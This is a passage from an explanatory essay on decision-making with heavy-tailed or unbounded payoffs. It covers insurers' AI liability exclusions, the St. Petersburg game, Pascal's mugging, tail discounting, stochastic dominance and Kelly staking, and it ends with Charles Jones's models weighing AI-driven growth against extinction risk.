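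According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are replacing the old ambiguity with explicit AI cover or, more commonly, exclusions. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) in July said insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use Verisk's exclusion forms. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that interest was high but that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The exclusions are optional, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber and property insurance, may still cover some AI losses.

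The exclusions are weak evidence that insurers expect AI losses to have a very heavy tail, because a payout limit already protects an insurer from a single enormous claim. With a limit of $10 million per incident, the lognormal and Pareto distributions in the frequency–severity example give similar expected payouts per incident, $2.2 million and $1.9 million. Verisk's main exclusion also removes small claims, which insurers wouldn't need to exclude if they were worried only about the tail.

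A payout limit doesn't help an insurer that can't estimate how often claims will occur, and it gives less protection if one flawed AI model leads to claims on many policies at once. A $10 million limit on each of 100 policies still allows a $1 billion loss. These problems seem more likely to explain the exclusions than a settled view of extreme losses. Insurers may also want to exclude AI from general policies so that they can sell separate cover for it. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co describes the exclusion forms as a step towards defining and pricing AI risk. Prices and limits for separate AI cover would reveal more about insurers' expectations than an exclusion, which shows only that they don't want to include the risk at the current premium.

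## Choosing when the expected payoff is unbounded

An insurer can exclude AI losses it can't price, but someone else then bears those losses and still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. This advice fails when expected payoffs are infinite, and it can lead to strange choices when those payoffs depend on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome.

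### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, which has probability 2^(−n), the player wins $2^n. Each possible n therefore adds $1 to the expected prize, and since n has no upper limit, the expected prize is infinite. Yet half of all players win only $2, and about 1 in 500 wins more than $1,000.

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the prizes (how much they are worth to the player) instead of the prizes themselves. He assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of money. Ignoring the player's other wealth, the expected utility is

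Σ 2^(−n) × n ln 2 = 2 ln 2 = ln 4,

so the game is worth the same as a certain $4.

Logarithmic utility solves only this version of the game. If the prize is e^(2^n) dollars, its logarithm is 2^n, so each possible n again adds 1 to the expected utility, making it infinite. Only a utility with an upper limit rules out every such game, because without a limit someone can always design prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

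An infinite expected value also has odd consequences. Every prize is finite, so a player who maximises expected value would swap any prize she had won for a ticket to a new game, even though the new ticket is no better than her first one was before the coin was tossed. A version of the game that always pays $1 more is better, yet both versions have the same infinite expected value.

### Pascal's mugging and the dismal theorem

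Finite payoffs can cause similar trouble. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward, obtained through superhuman powers. Suppose the wallet contains $100 and its owner gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. If the stranger promises $1,000 trillion, the expected reward is $1,000, so the owner should hand over the wallet. If the owner is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. As Tarsney (2018) explains in *Exceeding Expectations*, the owner can keep refusing only by lowering the probability at least as fast as the promise grows.

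The same reasoning can apply to charity. Bostrom estimated that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. If that estimate has even a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^30 saves 10^20 lives on average. That would outweigh any good a donor could do for people alive today.

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman derived a related result for losses, the "dismal theorem", in work on climate change. He assumed that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. In a common version of this assumption, the value quadruples each time consumption halves. The expected value of an extra dollar is then finite only if the probability of each further halving falls fast enough to offset this growth.

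Weitzman argued that because people have to estimate the variability of future consumption from limited data, their uncertainty gives the forecast a heavy tail. Far into that tail, each further halving of consumption is almost as likely as the last, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Uncertain growth rates made the mean time horizon infinite in much the same way. Taken literally, Weitzman's theorem implies that society should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption in the future.

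William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, including unlimited aversion to catastrophic losses. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits, so they don't treat even their own death as infinitely bad. A floor on consumption also removes the infinity. If consumption can't fall below 1% of today's level, an extra dollar is never more than 10,000 times as valuable as it is now. But with a floor of 0.1%, the limit rises to 1 million times, so the answer still depends heavily on an assumption about conditions nobody has observed.

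### Bounded utility, cutoffs and caps

Several methods can stop extreme outcomes from dominating a decision. Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund a long shot with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion lives, most of them in the distant future. On average, the long shot saves 10,000 lives, ten times as many as the safe option.

With bounded utility, the charity maximises expected utility but puts an upper limit on how good any outcome can be. For example, it could value saving x lives at x/(x + 1 million), which never exceeds 1. The safe option is then worth about 0.001 and the long shot about 0.000000001, so the charity chooses the safe option.

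The main drawback is that differences between very large stakes hardly matter. With this formula, saving 100 million lives for certain has a higher value (0.9901) than a 99% chance of saving 10 trillion (0.9900). Most people would probably accept a 1% risk of failure to save 100,000 times as many lives.

Another approach is to treat any probability below a cutoff as zero, however large the payoff. Monton (2019) recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. With a cutoff of one in a million, the long shot is worth nothing and the charity again chooses the safe option.

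A cutoff fails when one risk is split into many small ones, because each is then ignored. Suppose a company deploys an AI system at 10,000 sites, each with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of causing a disaster. Each risk is below the cutoff, but the chance of at least one disaster is 0.5%. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) gives an example in which every possible outcome has a probability below the cutoff. A player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but ignoring every unlikely outcome would leave nothing to evaluate.

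Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, "tail discounting", which ignores only the best and worst ends of the whole distribution, for example the most extreme millionth of the probability at each end, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's game, and it counts the 0.5% risk if the company assesses all its sites together. If the company assesses each site separately, the rule ignores the risk again.

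Tail discounting also depends heavily on the exact cutoff. It ranks saving one life with a probability just above the cutoff at least as high as saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either still recommends some extreme long shots or produces cyclic preferences. Someone with cyclic preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a trader could charge them a small fee for each swap until they were back to the option they started with.

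The charity could instead cap the size of outcomes. If it counts at most 1 billion lives, the long shot is worth one life on average, so the charity chooses the safe option. If the cap is above 1 trillion, it chooses the long shot. The cap therefore determines the decision, just as it determined the mean of a very heavy-tailed quantity. Caps make most sense when they reflect a real limit. If a casino can pay at most 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, the expected prize in the St. Petersburg game is $41.

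### Quantiles and expected shortfall

A company can compare options at a chosen quantile instead of averaging over all outcomes. Suppose one AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and another has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The 99th-percentile annual loss is $10 million for the first system and zero for the second, so a company using that quantile chooses the second, even though the expected annual loss is $50 million for the second and only $200,000 for the first. This happens because a quantile is a kind of probability cutoff, which leaves out the size of everything beyond it.

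Expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases corrects this. It is $10 million for the first system and $5 billion for the second, because half of the second system's worst cases cause a $10 billion loss, so the company chooses the first system. But if both systems had tails with an index of 1 or below, both expected shortfalls would be infinite, even if large losses were 100 times as likely with one as with the other.

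### Stochastic dominance

Another rule compares how likely each option is to pay at least a given amount. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach each amount and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

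Hardly anyone objects to choosing a dominant option, but often there isn't one. A 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives doesn't dominate a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second has a higher chance of saving at least 10. Tarsney's solution is to include uncertainty about everything else that matters to the decision-maker. For someone who cares about the total amount of good in the world, this includes all the good that exists regardless of the choice.

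Consider a gamble with an equal chance of saving two lives and causing one death. It doesn't dominate doing nothing, since it might make things worse. Now add an uncertain background total, measured in lives, and choose any overall total x:

- The gamble raises the chance of reaching x when the background falls short by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds.
- It lowers that chance when the background exceeds x by less than one life and the gamble fails.

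If the background distribution is spread widely enough, the two-life range is almost twice as probable as the one-life range beside it. The gamble then has a higher chance than doing nothing of reaching any given total, so it dominates doing nothing. This result also requires the tails of the background distribution to fall no faster than an exponential.

Tarsney calculates how this works when the background has a 95% chance of lying between −500 and 500 lives. He varies the chance of success and holds the chance of causing one death at 50%.

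| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for a better average than doing nothing | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance gives nearly the same answer as expected value. For the long shot, dominance requires a chance of success 12 times as high as expected value does, and raising the prize beyond 2,000 lives hardly lowers the required chance. The dominance rule therefore requires people to take most good ordinary bets but lets them decline many extreme ones, including Pascal's mugging.

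One drawback is that the rule's answer depends on uncertainty about things the decision can't affect. Tarsney considers the range of 1,000 lives implausibly narrow for someone who cares about the whole world. With a wider range, the rule requires choosing more long shots. The charity's long shot could dominate its safe option only if the background total had no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of falling within any given 1,000-life range, which is possible if the total includes all future lives. When neither option dominates, the rule permits both, so it doesn't help the charity choose.

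### Acceptable results across several models

Decision-makers often don't know which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and unbounded value among the four main challenges to expected utility theory. One response to imprecise probabilities is to choose an option that performs acceptably under every plausible model, even if it isn't the best under any of them.

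Suppose an insurer thinks a customer has a 1% chance each year of a loss above $100 million but doesn't know how heavy the tail is beyond that. It could charge $5 million a year for unlimited cover or $4 million for cover up to $1 billion. The table shows its expected annual profit for four possible tail indices, ignoring smaller losses (illustrative numbers, in millions of dollars).

| Tail index | Unlimited cover | Cover up to $1 billion |
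|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | −6.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | minus infinity | 0.4 |

Limited cover is profitable in all four models, so the insurer chooses it. If the true index is 3, the insurer gives up $1 million a year for this protection.

The result depends on which models the insurer includes. If it adds one with an index of 1.1 and a 2% chance of a large loss, limited cover loses $2.1 million a year and neither policy is acceptable. Adding enough pessimistic models would rule out every option, so someone still has to judge which models are plausible.

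### A paradox for tiny probabilities

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem extends beyond expected value. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of living for 10^50,000 years and almost certainly dies that night.

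Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Any theory for ranking such prospects must therefore have one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any certain gain, however good, an arbitrarily tiny chance of some larger finite gain is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a very slight fall in its probability.
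- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's series of trades. If a theory isn't timid, some payoff is always large enough to make the next small reduction in probability worthwhile. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Maximising expected value with no upper limit on value is reckless, while bounded utility and tail discounting are timid. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with timidity using a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone could multiply the number of lives saved by ten, but with a 1% chance that a successful attempt would save only 999. That seems clearly better. After 1,000 such changes, each saving one fewer life in the bad case, there is a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and a 0.1% chance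 of the bad case, which now saves nobody. In some case like this, a timid theory has to reject at least one of the changes.

Timidity can also make a decision depend on distant events. If the total value of the world is close to its upper limit because life went well in remote galaxies, helping millions of people here adds almost nothing. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes a similar argument using events in ancient Egypt. It concludes that it is more reasonable to accept extreme long shots, even when this means choosing a tiny chance of creating a vast number of happy lives over the certainty of saving one person from malaria.

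Wilkinson also questions the intuition that such choices are absurd, on the grounds that people handle small probabilities badly. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance.

Monton's case against long shots is that people who maximise expected utility can end up, with high probability, needlessly poor and close to death. Beckstead and Thomas add that recklessness leads to the same problem as the St. Petersburg game, in which a gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. Given a few weak assumptions, recklessness also makes even a tiny chance of an infinite reward better than any finite reward.

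The psychological evidence seems to weaken both sides. If people can't judge small probabilities well, their dislike of long shots may be a mistake, but so may the probabilities they assign to those long shots. Nobody has a track record that could distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. This is a good practical reason not to base spending decisions on such a number, though it doesn't settle which theory is correct.

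A rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million would still count extinction from AI, since forecasts of 0.38% or 3% are far above that cutoff. The paradox matters more for a single donor or researcher, whose effect on that risk may be tiny.

### Kelly staking for repeated bets

If someone can make the same kind of bet many times, there is a well-established rule for how much to stake. Suppose a bet has a 1% chance of winning at net odds of 199 to 1, so a $1 stake brings either a $199 profit or a $1 loss. The expected profit is

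0.01 × 199 − 0.99 × 1 = $1,

or 100% of the stake. Someone who maximised expected wealth would stake everything each time, and would have a 99% chance of being ruined by the first bet.

In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the chance of winning is p, the net odds are b and the bettor stakes a fraction f of her wealth, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

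p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest at

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

For the 199-to-1 bet, f is 0.01 − 0.99/199, or 0.5%. At that stake, wealth doubles about every 360 bets in the long run. If the bettor stakes 5% each time, her expected wealth after 100 bets is about 130 times her starting wealth, but her median wealth is only 7% of what she started with. Her expected wealth is high because a few runs have many wins.

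The right stake is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated probability. If the true chance of winning is 0.5% instead of 1%, the bet has no expected profit and the right stake is zero. A forecaster therefore needs to be able to distinguish 0.5% from 1% to know whether to bet.

Kelly's rule works because the bettor keeps most of her wealth after each loss and can bet again. Humanity can't limit its stake to 0.5% when it risks extinction, and it couldn't bet again after losing. Kelly's formula values losing everything at the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so it would reject even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, whatever the benefit. This doesn't help in practice, because doing nothing also carries some risk of extinction. Tarsney similarly objects to justifying expected value by its long-run results, because nobody makes an infinite series of independent choices.

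### How much extinction risk is worth accepting for growth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He gives extinction a utility of zero rather than minus infinity, so some risk can be acceptable even with logarithmic utility.

In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. He chose these figures only as illustrations. It is best to keep using AI until

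value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk,

which is 10 here. In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption becomes less valuable compared with staying alive.

How quickly the ratio rises depends on a parameter γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If we set today's consumption to c = 1, the ratio is 6 + ln c when γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) and 7c − 1 when γ = 2. Consumption must therefore grow 55-fold for the ratio to reach 10 when γ = 1, but only by 57% when γ = 2.

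| Utility | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target ratio is 5, which is already below today's 6, so it is best not to use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. With logarithmic utility, doubling this small risk therefore reduces the optimal period of use from 40 years to zero.

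When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would therefore make life only a sixth better, while extinction would lose all of it. But utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, as in Weitzman's theorem. The formula also implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is clearly wrong for many people, so it shouldn't be used to decide what risks the world's poorest people would accept.

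In Jones's second model, adopting the AI brings a one-time risk of extinction and, if people survive, permanently faster growth. He also considers a case where AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Utility | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
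|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts future years by 1% plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the present value of a life whose years are equally valuable by a third. A 25% risk of extinction would exactly cancel that gain, so most of the acceptable risk in the last row comes from longer lives.

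Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This result depends partly on a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

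The tournament forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. With 10% growth and no change in life expectancy, both forecasts are below the limit of 4.9% at γ = 2, but only the superforecasters' is below the limit of 1.9% at γ = 3. The comparison is rough because the forecasts include futures in which nobody builds such a system. If AI doubled life expectancy, both forecasts would be far below the limit.

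Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse because it also prevents future generations from existing, so they would accept less risk. The model also assumes that the growth is certain if humanity survives, and it leaves out spending on safety.

The model also omits the option to wait. With γ = 2, 10% growth and no change in life expectancy, a one-year delay reduces expected welfare only slightly in this model. With an extinction risk of 3% now, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points (calculated from Jones's formulas). *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post, extends the model and considers pauses. Its author reported in August 2025 that the original calculations contained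 an error and that, with the corrected code, pausing was optimal in some cases.
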